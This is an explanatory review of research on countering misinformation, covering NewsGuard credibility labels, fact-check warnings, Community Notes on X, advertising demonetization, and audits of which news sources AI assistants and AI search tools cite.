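NewsGuard is a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. Its browser extension puts an icon next to links in search results and social media feeds. In 2020, the icon was a green shield for sites that scored 60 or more and a red shield for sites below 60.

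In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested whether these icons change what people read and believe. They surveyed Americans twice between late May and the end of June 2020, and 3,337 people completed both surveys. During the first survey, they offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install the extension. They also had records of the websites that 968 participants visited on a computer.

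On average, the icons had no detectable effect. People in the treatment group did not read more reliable news or less unreliable news, and their trust in the media did not change. They were as likely as the control group to believe false statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The trial was large enough to detect changes as small as about 9% of a standard deviation in reading habits and 6.5% in attitudes.

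The paper gives two different figures for how many people in the treatment group used the extension. In one passage, 80% passed checks at both the start and end of the trial, while in another, only 57% of those who finished the study had installed it. If the lower figure is right, the trial could have missed an effect on the reading habits of people who installed it of up to about 0.16 standard deviations (0.09 ÷ 0.57), which is still small.

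Most participants had little room to improve, because more than 65% had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the trial. But among the tenth of participants whose news had the lowest average score beforehand, the extension raised the average score by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after it.

NewsGuard emphasizes this gain in its account of the trial, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from a tenth of the sample, only about 97 people split between the treatment and control groups, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the null result. The gain was also larger after July 1, when the free extension stopped showing ratings. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people had gradually learned which sites to avoid, but chance could easily produce the same pattern in so small a group.

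Only 1.5% of all participants had an average score below 60, so at least 85% of the bottom tenth read news that was, on average, reliable by NewsGuard's standard. It is therefore also a stretch to call these people heavy users of misinformation.

Participants may not have seen the icons often. The researchers did not record what appeared on people's screens, but before the trial the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where several icons would appear at once.

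### Warnings on false claims

Warnings about specific claims have done better, at least in surveys. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarizes 21 experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand ran with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw true and false headlines and either rated their accuracy or said how likely they were to share them. In the treatment groups, most false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning.

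The warnings reduced belief in the false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. These are relative changes, so if 30 out of 100 people would believe a headline without a warning, about 22 would believe it with one, or about 26 if all 100 distrusted fact-checkers.

A warning works even on people who distrust whoever wrote it. Martel and Rand suggest that some people object to how fact-checkers choose their targets but still trust their verdicts. Others may treat the warning only as a prompt to look at the headline more carefully.

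An experiment in Kenya and Nigeria had a very different result. In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) recruited Facebook users through advertisements and showed them posts about preventing and curing COVID-19 in a Messenger chat. The main stage had 10,531 participants. The control group wanted to share 46.6% of the false posts. Fact-check labels lowered this by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.8-point fall to a 1.6-point rise.

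Even a 2.8-point fall would be a relative reduction of only 6%, about a quarter of what Martel and Rand found. Suggesting related articles from verified sources did not help either. But a general reminder to think about accuracy, with no label on any post, reduced intended sharing of false posts by 2.3 points.

Offer-Westort and colleagues point out that people's beliefs differ from their decisions to share, and they measured only intentions to share. But this can't fully explain the null result, because the American experiments found an effect on sharing too. The studies also differed in country, subject matter and recruitment method, any of which might explain the gap. A warning tested on American political headlines may therefore not work equally well on health rumors in Lagos.

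These surveys also showed participants each headline and asked a question about it, which makes a label hard to miss. In the NewsGuard trial, people browsed as they normally would. Part of the difference in results may come from how attentive people were, so the results do not establish that claim labels are better than source labels.

### When the absence of a label looks like approval

Labeling some false items may make the others more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, show that even a perfectly rational reader would make this inference. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has probability p of being true, and that fact-checkers examine a fraction c of all headlines, never make mistakes, and label only the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unlabeled headline is true is:

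P(true | no label) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If fact-checkers label only the headlines they find to be false, a missing label can make a headline more likely to be true. For a reader who starts out giving a headline a 50% chance of being true and thinks fact-checkers examine 75% of headlines, a missing label raises that chance to 80%. If the reader thinks they examine 1%, it barely raises the chance above 50%. If fact-checkers also label the headlines they find to be true, the effect disappears, because a missing label then means only that nobody has checked the headline.

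In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried Facebook's warning at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants who saw no warnings gave the false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Among those who saw warnings, the average was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for false headlines without one. This group also rated true headlines slightly higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.530.

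In the second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines. The label was much more obvious this time, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Without labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were labeled, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the labeled ones and 36.2% of the rest. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the increase for unlabeled headlines became a slight decrease, as the model predicts.

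The labels in that experiment still reduced intended sharing of false headlines overall, from 29.8% to about 21%, because they covered most of the false headlines. If the two effects stayed the same size, labels would need to cover about a third of false headlines to break even (6.4 ÷ (13.7 + 6.4) ≈ 0.32). Real fact-checkers probably label a much smaller share.

However, the size of the effects would probably change. The researchers had told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, which gave them good reason to treat a missing label as approval. In the model, the effect depends on how much checking readers think takes place, so it should be small among readers who know that fact-checkers check very little. Many readers may not know this. In the first experiment, 21.5% of the participants asked about the unlabeled headlines thought that someone had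 checked and verified them.

Warnings reduced belief and intended sharing more among people whose politics matched the headline than among other people. Neither experiment found that warnings backfired on those whose politics matched.

### Community Notes on X

X lets users write notes that correct posts or add context to them. Other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Meta replaced its fact-checkers with a similar system. In an experiment with claims about homelessness, *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in false claims as much as expert fact-checks did.

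Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured what happens after a note appears. They tracked 40,078 posts for which users had proposed notes between March and June 2023. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared:

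effect at time t = Yₜ − (w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + …)

Yₜ is a count for the post with the note, such as its reposts, and Y₁ₜ, Y₂ₜ and so on are the same count for the comparison posts. The researchers chose the weights so that the average closely tracked the post's reposts, likes, replies and views for up to 12 hours before the note appeared. They took any later gap as their estimate of the note's effect, after correcting for imperfect matches.

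| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | Down 46.1% | Down 11.6% |
| Likes | Down 44.1% | Down 13.3% |
| Replies | Down 21.9% | Down 6.9% |
| Views | Down 13.5% | Down 5.5% |

The main weakness of this method is that posts whose notes never appeared may have been less clearly false. But the results were similar when the researchers limited the comparison posts to those with highly rated notes. They also reran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect in that hour, as expected if the method is sound.

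The second column is much smaller because most of the sharing happened before the notes appeared. Only about a quarter of reposts (11.6 ÷ 46.1) were still to come. The fastest quarter of notes appeared within 12 hours and cut total reposts by 24.9%. The slowest quarter took 47 hours or more and cut them by 0.1%. Views of posts with these late notes grew 13.6% more than expected, so a late note may draw attention to a post that people had stopped looking at.

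The notes also reduced endorsement much more than exposure. A post with a note stays in the feed, and most of the drop in views probably came from people reposting it less. Slaughter and colleagues caution that people who see a false claim and doubt it may still come to believe it later.

A larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, May 2026), reached similar conclusions. It used posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and estimated that notes cut the reposts that came after them by 61.2%, but total reposts by only 14.9%. The median note took 18.1 hours to appear, while posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. If every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by an estimated 52.3%.

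*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) found that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever display one. If those posts received a typical number of reposts, a 14.9% cut in their reposts would reduce reposts across all posts with proposed notes by only about 2%. This may be why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no evidence that introducing Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading tweets.

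Notes also don't seem to make the people who get them post less misleading content afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compared users whose posts received notes with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that never appeared. It tracked 19,854 accounts across both groups for four weeks before and after the note, or an equivalent time for the comparison posts. A first note changed the number of posts a user wrote by −0.1% (confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%), and there was no significant change in misleading posts.

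An AI model rated how misleading each account's earlier posts were. The quarter of accounts rated most misleading posted 10.2% more after their first note. They may also have posted more misleading material, but the evidence for that is weaker. This looks like backlash, though the study can't show whether these people were angry about the note or enjoying the attention.

### NewsGuard ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini

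On May 12, 2026, NewsGuard announced that its browser extension now works inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Users see the ratings only if they install the extension, which costs $4.95 a month after a free two-week trial. The announcement doesn't mention any agreement with OpenAI or Google.

The extension shows a score next to the sources the assistant cites and gives access to a longer report on each site. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 with advice to "proceed with maximum caution".

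No independent test of these ratings inside chatbots seems to be public, and the announcement includes no evidence that they change what users believe or do. The trial by Aslett and colleagues is the closest evidence, but it tested icons in search results and feeds. Outside researchers may need NewsGuard's permission to run a new trial, because its Chrome Web Store listing states that its terms prohibit research use.

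NewsGuard has a commercial interest in persuading people that assistants use bad sources. Six weeks after the announcement, it launched its own chatbot, which costs $6 a month and draws only on an allowlist of about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard rates as reliable. At the launch, NewsGuard claimed that leading chatbots spread false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. In May, it had put the figure at 28.79% for a slightly different set of chatbots. NewsGuard's ratings are also the subject of legal disputes (see "Political bias, notice and appeal").

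NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives, though some AI summaries in search results called for more caution. Two NewsGuard researchers helped write the questions, so the company's involvement does not always lead to alarming results. The test covered only state propaganda, and chatbots may do worse on other subjects.

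People need help judging what chatbots report. Only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true, according to the Pew Research Center. But a score next to a citation helps only people who look at the citations, and few users open them (see "How users respond to an assistant's choice of sources"). Many cited pages may also have no score, because NewsGuard rates mainly news and information sites, and news outlets made up only 9% of the citations in Yang's study of AI search.

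A label leaves the choice with the reader, which is its main appeal to people who worry about a company deciding what others may see. In a feed or a list of search results, a reader who sees a red icon can choose a different link. But a chatbot has already read the page and written its answer before the score appears. The reader may not be able to tell which sentences depend on TASS, or whether TASS was right about the border crossing. They can ask for a new answer without that source, but only if they notice the score.

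## Withdrawing advertising from contested publishers

Like a label, demonetization leaves the page or video available. It can reduce exposure only if the publisher then produces less or the platform also ranks the item lower. Most of the research measures income or output, and very little measures audiences.

### How advertising pays a website or channel

When someone opens a web page, an automated auction decides which ads fill the slots. Most advertisers leave the bidding to an ad platform, so they have little control over where their ads appear. Google's platform places ads on more than two million sites besides Google's own. The advertiser pays the site, which shares a percentage with the platform (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, 2024, *The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation*).

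An advertiser can withdraw by bidding only on a list of approved sites or by blocking a list of bad ones. Developers can give an assistant's search tool the same two kinds of list. An ad platform can also stop working with a site, which cuts the site off from every advertiser that uses the platform.

YouTube shares ad revenue with creators in its Partner Program. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2020 a channel needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year to join. Each video also had to meet advertiser-friendly guidelines that went beyond YouTube's ordinary rules. These guidelines restricted profanity, tobacco and sensitive subjects, so a video could be demonetized without being false or extreme. Software made the first decision and could change it several times over the next two days. Creators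 could then appeal to a human reviewer. YouTube could also demonetize an entire channel.

### Which videos lose their ads

Dunna and colleagues followed 354,884 videos from 9,695 channels for seven weeks in the summer of 2020. They found the channels on YouTube's Trending page and through Reddit links, many of which were posted in forums that were political or that Reddit had banned or quarantined. At least every two hours, a program loaded each video five times and checked whether the page's code called for ads. This method would no longer work, because in November 2020 YouTube began showing ads on videos that earn their creators nothing.

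About 0.5% of the videos lost their ads after publication, and more than a quarter of those got them back. About 11% never had ads during the study, with a share of 23% for channels found through Reddit and 7% for those found through Trending. Some creators may have chosen not to run ads, so the researchers left this group out of their main analysis. The results below therefore cover only videos that lost ads they already had, which may be a small part of all demonetization.

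*Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) gives a rough idea of how common demonetization is among conspiracy channels. Of 815 channels, 348 never showed an ad, although the researchers' program visited each about a thousand times on average. Another 182 showed ads on some videos but none on others that the program visited 30 or more times, so YouTube probably demonetized both whole channels and single videos. Some of the 348 may never have qualified for the Partner Program, though.

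In the data that Dunna and colleagues collected, large channels fared better:

| Subscribers | Videos that lost their ads | Share of those that got them back | Median time until ads returned | Estimated effect on growth in channel views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 9.5 days | +16.1 points (not significant) |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 5.5 days | −30.1 points |
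| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 4.7 days | +5.4 points (not significant) |

YouTube told creators that its reviewers prioritized videos with a lot of traffic, which would help explain the faster reversals. Most views come early in a video's life, so a small creator who waits nine days may recover little of the money.

The rates also varied by subject. Videos about basketball lost their ads most often (6.4%), probably because many of them copied footage of games. Videos about Islam lost them 4.2% of the time, and only 1.9% of those got them back. The researchers watched some of these videos and could not explain the decisions. Videos about American party politics lost their ads only 0.26% of the time. Dunna and colleagues take this as evidence against political bias, but the topic covers both parties, so the rate can't show whether YouTube treated one of them worse.

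### The one measure of audiences

The last column of the table is the closest thing in these studies to a measure of exposure. For each demonetized video, Dunna and colleagues calculated a ratio for the whole channel:

growth ratio = new views in the 7 days after ÷ new views in the 7 days before

On average, channels got 9.9% fewer new views in the week after a video lost its ads. Channels in a comparison group, whose videos all kept their ads, got 1.9% more. The difference is 11.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 21.5.

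This is weak evidence that demonetization reduces audiences. The 226 demonetized videos came from only 109 channels, and the researchers calculated the interval as if each video were independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. Only the middle group of channels had a significant fall. For the 88 demonetized videos with captions, channel views rose by 24%. Whatever led YouTube to demonetize a video, such as a copyright problem, may also have affected the channel's views independently of the demonetization.

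If the fall is real, lost income probably didn't cause it, because a week is very little time for a creator to run out of money and make fewer videos. Dunna and colleagues think their result supports creators' older suspicion that YouTube recommends demonetized videos less. If so, the fall would be an effect of demotion and would not be evidence of what happens when a platform withdraws only the money.

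### Donations, merchandise and other income

A creator who loses ad revenue can still ask viewers for money. In *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube*, Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) searched the descriptions of 71 million videos for links to outside income: donation pages, the channel's own products, cryptocurrency addresses and affiliate links, which pay the creator a commission on sales. The videos came from 136,091 English-language channels with at least 10,000 subscribers.

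The study also compared 479 fringe channels with channels of similar age, subject, output and views. Of the fringe channels, 200 were far-right and 279 belonged to the "manosphere", a mix of anti-feminist communities.

| Channels | Any outside income | Donations | Own products | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels in the large sample | 60.6% | 28.4% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| How-to and style | 85.4% | 23.5% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
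| Gaming | 68.0% | 49.7% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Music | 47.6% | 17.2% | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| Fringe channels | 68% | 48% | 17% | 11% |
| Channels matched to the fringe ones | 56% | 28% | 11% | 2% |

This study shows that fringe channels had links to other sources of income. It does not show that they replaced lost advertising, as people often assume, because the comparison does not separate channels that had lost their ads from channels that still had them. Gaming channels asked for donations and sold their own products about as often as fringe channels did, and nobody thinks YouTube had forced most of them to do so. The fringe channels' heavy use of cryptocurrency is more distinctive. Hua and colleagues suggest that fringe creators may have expected payment companies to drop them too.

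The sums were modest for a typical channel. Among the 97 fringe channels that linked to Patreon, a service for paying creators monthly, the median lifetime income from it was $5,540. For the 58 channels with Bitcoin or Ethereum addresses, the median was $1,155. Neither figure includes merchandise or other donation services. Of five such services popular with fringe creators, three had gone offline by April 2021.

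Outside income may also help a channel produce more. Hua and colleagues matched 5,730 pairs of channels from the large sample, in which one channel had just posted its first link to outside income. Over the next year, the channels with links made 63 videos on average, while their matches made 44. The links may not have caused the difference, since a creator who decides to take YouTube more seriously might add links and post more at the same time. But if income from followers does support output, demonetizing a channel with devoted followers may do little to reduce how many videos it makes. Hua and colleagues also worry that depending on a small, loyal audience could encourage more divisive content.

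### Companies that pay for misinformation without knowing it

Websites depend on many advertisers, most of which seem not to know which sites they support. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024) combined lists of misinformation sites from NewsGuard, the Global Disinformation Index and earlier research. They then examined which of 42,595 advertisers appeared on 5,485 websites from 2019 to 2021.

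Of the 1,276 misinformation sites, 74.5% carried advertising. Among the 100 most active advertisers, about 80% of those that used ad platforms in a given week had ads on a misinformation site that week, compared with 8% of those that didn't. The gap remained large after adjusting for industry and time, though companies that use ad platforms may also advertise more widely.

The researchers also surveyed 442 people, mostly executives and managers who had attended business courses at two universities. Only 20% believed that their own company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Many asked the researchers to check, and of the companies included in the advertising data, about 81% had ads on such sites. The two percentages come from different groups, since not everyone asked for a check and not every company was in the data. Even so, 62% of those who learned that their company's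 ads had appeared on these sites said they were surprised.

Customers may punish companies whose ads appear on misinformation sites. In an experiment, 4,039 Americans chose a $25 gift card from one of six companies. Some then learned that the company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites, and all could then change their choice. About 4% of the control group switched, and the information raised that by 13 percentage points. It still raised switching by 10 points when participants also learned that ad platforms played a large part in placing the ads. By their own ratings, those who switched after getting the information gave up about $9.85 in value on average.

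The experiment used a real reward, so it is better evidence than asking people what they would do. But more than four in five people kept their first choice, even though the researchers showed them the information just before they decided. Few shoppers will ever see such a notice. The study also didn't track what companies did next, so it can't show that consumer pressure would reduce misinformation sites' revenue, much less their readership.

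### Ad platforms mostly dropped small sites

When ad platforms themselves cut off sites, they may choose the ones that matter least. In 2022 the European Union published a stronger voluntary code in which many companies promised to demonetize disinformation. *Before & After* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024) checked 461 misinformation sites in December 2021 and again in January 2024. A site can publish a file naming the ad companies it works with, and each ad company can publish a file naming the sites it pays. The study counted a relationship only if both files confirmed it.

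Google's relationships with these sites fell by 51% and Amazon's by 37%, but six of the nine largest ad networks cut theirs by at most 5.4%. The cuts fell mainly on sites with few visitors. Most relationships survived among the most popular fifth of sites, which had roughly 290,000 or more visits a month, and Amazon worked with more of these popular sites than before.

Papadogiannakis and colleagues conclude that the code has had little effect on the sites that account for most misinformation traffic. However, they sorted the sites by traffic in January 2024, after the cuts. Some sites may have been small by then because losing their ads had forced them to publish less, in which case demonetization had worked on them. Comparing each site's traffic before and after it lost its ads could settle this, but the study does not report that comparison.

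No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how demonetization changes a publisher's audience; recent work still focuses on money. The Global Disinformation Index's *2026 Monetisation of Harmful Content in the German Online Ecosystem* (2026) estimates that one German-language creator could be earning up to €15,000 a month from harmful content. What To Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examines whether Facebook accounts with at least ten ratings from fact-checkers lost access to Meta's payments.

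### Fewer visits when an AI answers first

Assistants don't usually pay the sites they cite, apart from some licensing deals (see "Which sources AI assistants cite and leave out"), so they have no regular payment to withdraw. The closest equivalent is a lost visit. A reader who gets the answer from an assistant may never open the publisher's page, and the publisher then can't show them an ad or sell them a subscription there. If the answer doesn't name the publisher, the publisher also gets no credit.

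Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how many visits Wikipedia lost after Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024. They compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles, whose readers live mostly in countries where overviews were not yet standard. By the end of 2024, visits to the English articles had fallen by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. They estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

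Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole drop happened there, American search visits fell by roughly 12% to 14% (0.0482 ÷ 0.4 and 0.0545 ÷ 0.4). The real figure is probably lower, because Google began introducing overviews in other countries later that year. English speakers may also have adopted chatbots faster than Germans and French people, which would produce the same pattern without any effect from the overviews.

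Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarize more direct evidence from Agarwal and Sen, whose two-week experiment with 1,000 users found that overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results. But another study found that comments on Reddit increased, perhaps because overviews often cite Reddit, which rarely ranks near the top of ordinary results.

### An audit of Canadian news in four chatbots

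*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok use Canadian journalism. The first part asked them about 2,267 news stories from January 2024 to February 2026 with web search turned off. For events before the end of the models' training data, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of the story. Of those answers, 92% gave no source. A model answering from memory often cannot identify which outlet a fact came from, so the second part is a better test of attribution.

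In that part, the researchers turned search on and asked about 140 other articles, all from February 2026, without naming the outlet or requesting sources. Of the 560 answers, 52% included a link to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The models named the outlet that had published the article less often, in 1% to 16% of answers depending on the model.

| | Covered some of the article's distinctive reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site | Named the outlet when the user named it and asked for sources |
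|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% |
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% |

Bridgman and Owen cite the last column as evidence that naming sources is technically possible and that leaving them out is a design choice. They are probably right, but the questions in that column already contained the outlet's name, so a model could score well by repeating it.

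They also describe the answers as substitutes for the articles. Most of the answers in the first column covered only part of the reporting, and the audit did not measure whether anyone skipped visiting an article because of the answer. The researchers used the companies' cheaper models through developer tools in February 2026. Consumer apps may display sources differently, and all four companies update their models often.

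Paywalls made little difference. The models covered distinctive reporting from 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, usually because another site had the same story. A newspaper can therefore lose readers to a free copy of its own reporting.

Demonetization is meant for publishers with a poor record, but any publisher whose work an assistant can summarize can lose visits, including Wikipedia, the public broadcaster CBC and the *Toronto Star*. An assistant that prefers reliable sources may shift more of the loss onto them, unless its citations send enough readers back (see "How users respond to an assistant's choice of sources"). Reliable sites may also have more subscription income to lose. In the data that Ahmad and colleagues collected, 2.7% of the misinformation sites had a paywall, compared with 25% of the other American news sites.

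## Which sources AI assistants cite and leave out

An assistant's citations determine which publishers get the few visits that remain, and are the easiest of its choices for outsiders to study. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) also traced the steps before the citation. Every day for the last 18 days of the 2026 US midterm campaign, they asked five AI models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five for each model, race and day.

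### From a voter's question to the citations

A model's training ends long before election day, so it has to search the web for polls and recent news. The models already differed in the first step, which is choosing what to search for.

| Model | What it searched for | News outlet it relied on most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | AP |
| Gemini | Candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
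| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Grok | Candidates, main issues and how to vote | *The New York Times* |

About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations went to news, and it also used Wikipedia and polls. Claude may have cited so few campaign sites because it seldom looked up candidates' positions, and so rarely came across the pages where candidates explain them. Its citations alone don't show that it judged those sites untrustworthy.

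Miyazaki and Thompson found that when two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs of answers had less than 10% of their sources in common. If two answers cite five sources each and share one, they cite nine different sources in total, so the overlap is 11%. That is higher than the overlap for most pairs in the study, if it was counted this way. A publisher missing from one assistant may therefore be prominent in another. Low overlap doesn't imply that the sources are bad, since many sound pages cover any Senate race.

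Counting citations by outlet can also mislead. Yahoo republishes other newsrooms' articles, so its count includes reporting it didn't do. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on elections and other events, more often than any site that combines polls. Source rating lists mainly cover news sites, so they are little help in judging Kalshi, a state election office or a campaign page.

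### Yang's 366,087 citations

Yang's 2025 analysis used questions that people had asked, unlike Miyazaki and Thompson, who wrote their own question. It covers 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 on a website where users compare two AI answers to the same question. The answers came from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 websites. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets, while 10% went to social media. The table covers the news citations.

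| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets cited at least once | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share going to left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Share going to right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Share going to high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

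Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and AP received 12.2%. No outlet received more than 4.3% of the news citations from Google's models or 3.2% of those from Perplexity's.

The Gini index measures how unequally the citations are spread. It compares every outlet with every other:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2U²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, U is the number of outlets, and x̄ is the average number of citations per outlet. A value of 0 means every outlet gets the same number of citations, and a value near 1 means a few outlets get almost all of them.

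An assistant can have a low Gini index while citing few outlets. One that cites two outlets four times each has an index of 0. If it also cites two more outlets once each, the index rises to 0.3, even though its readers now see twice as many outlets. Perplexity has a higher index than Google in the table, although its top 20 outlets get a smaller share, because many of the outlets it cites appear only once or twice.

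The leaning score depends on whether Democrats or Republicans share an outlet's links on Twitter. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. By this standard, *The New York Times* and CNN are in the center, while PBS and *The Atlantic* are on the left. The citations would look even more left-leaning if the *Times* were put on the left. The gap remained after Yang accounted for the topic and type of question, with estimated baselines of 18.5% for left-leaning outlets and 2.5% for right-leaning ones. The section "Political bias, notice and appeal" covers whether such a mix amounts to bias.

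The quality score combines ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check with the Iffy index of unreliable sites and two lists by fact-checkers and researchers. Low-quality outlets received only about 4% to 10% of citations to rated outlets, and these figures depend on a few ratings. Google's models cited indiatimes.com, the home of *The Times of India*, more than any other news outlet, and it counts as low-quality. It received 4.3% of their news citations, so this one large newspaper group probably accounts for more than half of Google's low-quality share.

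The companies have since replaced the models that Yang studied. Some of the patterns may have survived, because models from the same company cited very similar outlets, with similarity scores from 0.82 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Scores between models from different companies ranged from 0.11 to 0.58. This suggests that the choice of outlets depends more on what a company's models share, such as a search engine or standing instructions, than on the particular model. A company could therefore change which outlets its assistant cites by changing its search engine, without releasing a new model.

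### Compared with ordinary search

Ordinary search engines also favor large outlets and lean left, so the figures above don't show what AI added to these biases. Three recent papers compare AI systems with ordinary search, and their findings at first seem to contradict one another.

For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search tools and through ordinary Google and Bing. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States in the summer of 2025 or from related questions that Google suggested. Another 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

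*The Rise of AI Search* compared Google's AI Overviews with the ordinary results on the same pages. It took 12,000 queries from collections of real searches, including shopping and COVID-19 queries, and ran them in 2024 and again in 2025.

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, every day for a week in May 2025. They compared the answers with Google News.

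| | Range of sources | Credibility | Political leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fewer sources per answer, but more from little-visited sites | Most AI tools between Google and Bing, Gemini lowest | All systems left of center |
| *The Rise of AI Search* | Fewer little-visited sites | More low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones | Less left-leaning than ordinary results |
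| Minici and colleagues | Fewer outlets | GPT-4o-Mini better than Google News, Gemini about the same | GPT-4o-Mini and Claude further right than Google News, Gemini further left |

The results on political leaning are the easiest to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues report each system's own leaning, while the other two papers report differences from Google. AI Overviews can therefore lean left, but less than ordinary search results do.

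The studies probably disagree about little-visited sites because they tested different products. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini cited much more obscure sites than ordinary Google search did, while ChatGPT cited slightly more popular ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test AI Overviews. They found that 37% of websites appeared only in AI answers, but they pooled six AI tools and compared them with two search engines, and any six tools will turn up many sites that two others miss. A better figure is the overlap for single queries, which averaged under 40% between any AI tool and either search engine.

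A single AI answer usually shows fewer sources than a page of search results, even if AI answers draw on varied sources over thousands of queries. Zhang and colleagues found that AI answers cited 4.3 web pages on average, while the first page of ordinary results listed 10.3. For a typical topic, Minici and colleagues found about 20 outlets in a week of Google News, 13 in Claude's answers and 11 in GPT-4o-Mini's. Gemini averaged 15, which was not significantly different from Google News.

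Credibility is harder to compare because a few websites can determine the result, even though all three papers rely on Media Bias/Fact Check. Wikipedia made up 32% of all the rated citations in Zhang and colleagues' data and 41% of Gemini's. Wikipedia's converted score was −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, slightly below the midpoint. Readers who trust Wikipedia more than that would rank Gemini higher. Bing came out best partly because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, which has a score of 6.3. Bing's lead may therefore be weak evidence of how well it chooses among websites other than its own.

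The quality of an assistant's sources also depends on its search tool, so a company can use a capable model and still get poor sources. Yang summarizes an audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who connected GPT-4o to a news database and sent it over 80,000 queries about 11 countries holding elections. Their tool returned more low-quality content than Google News, and the gap was widest for queries about right-wing parties.

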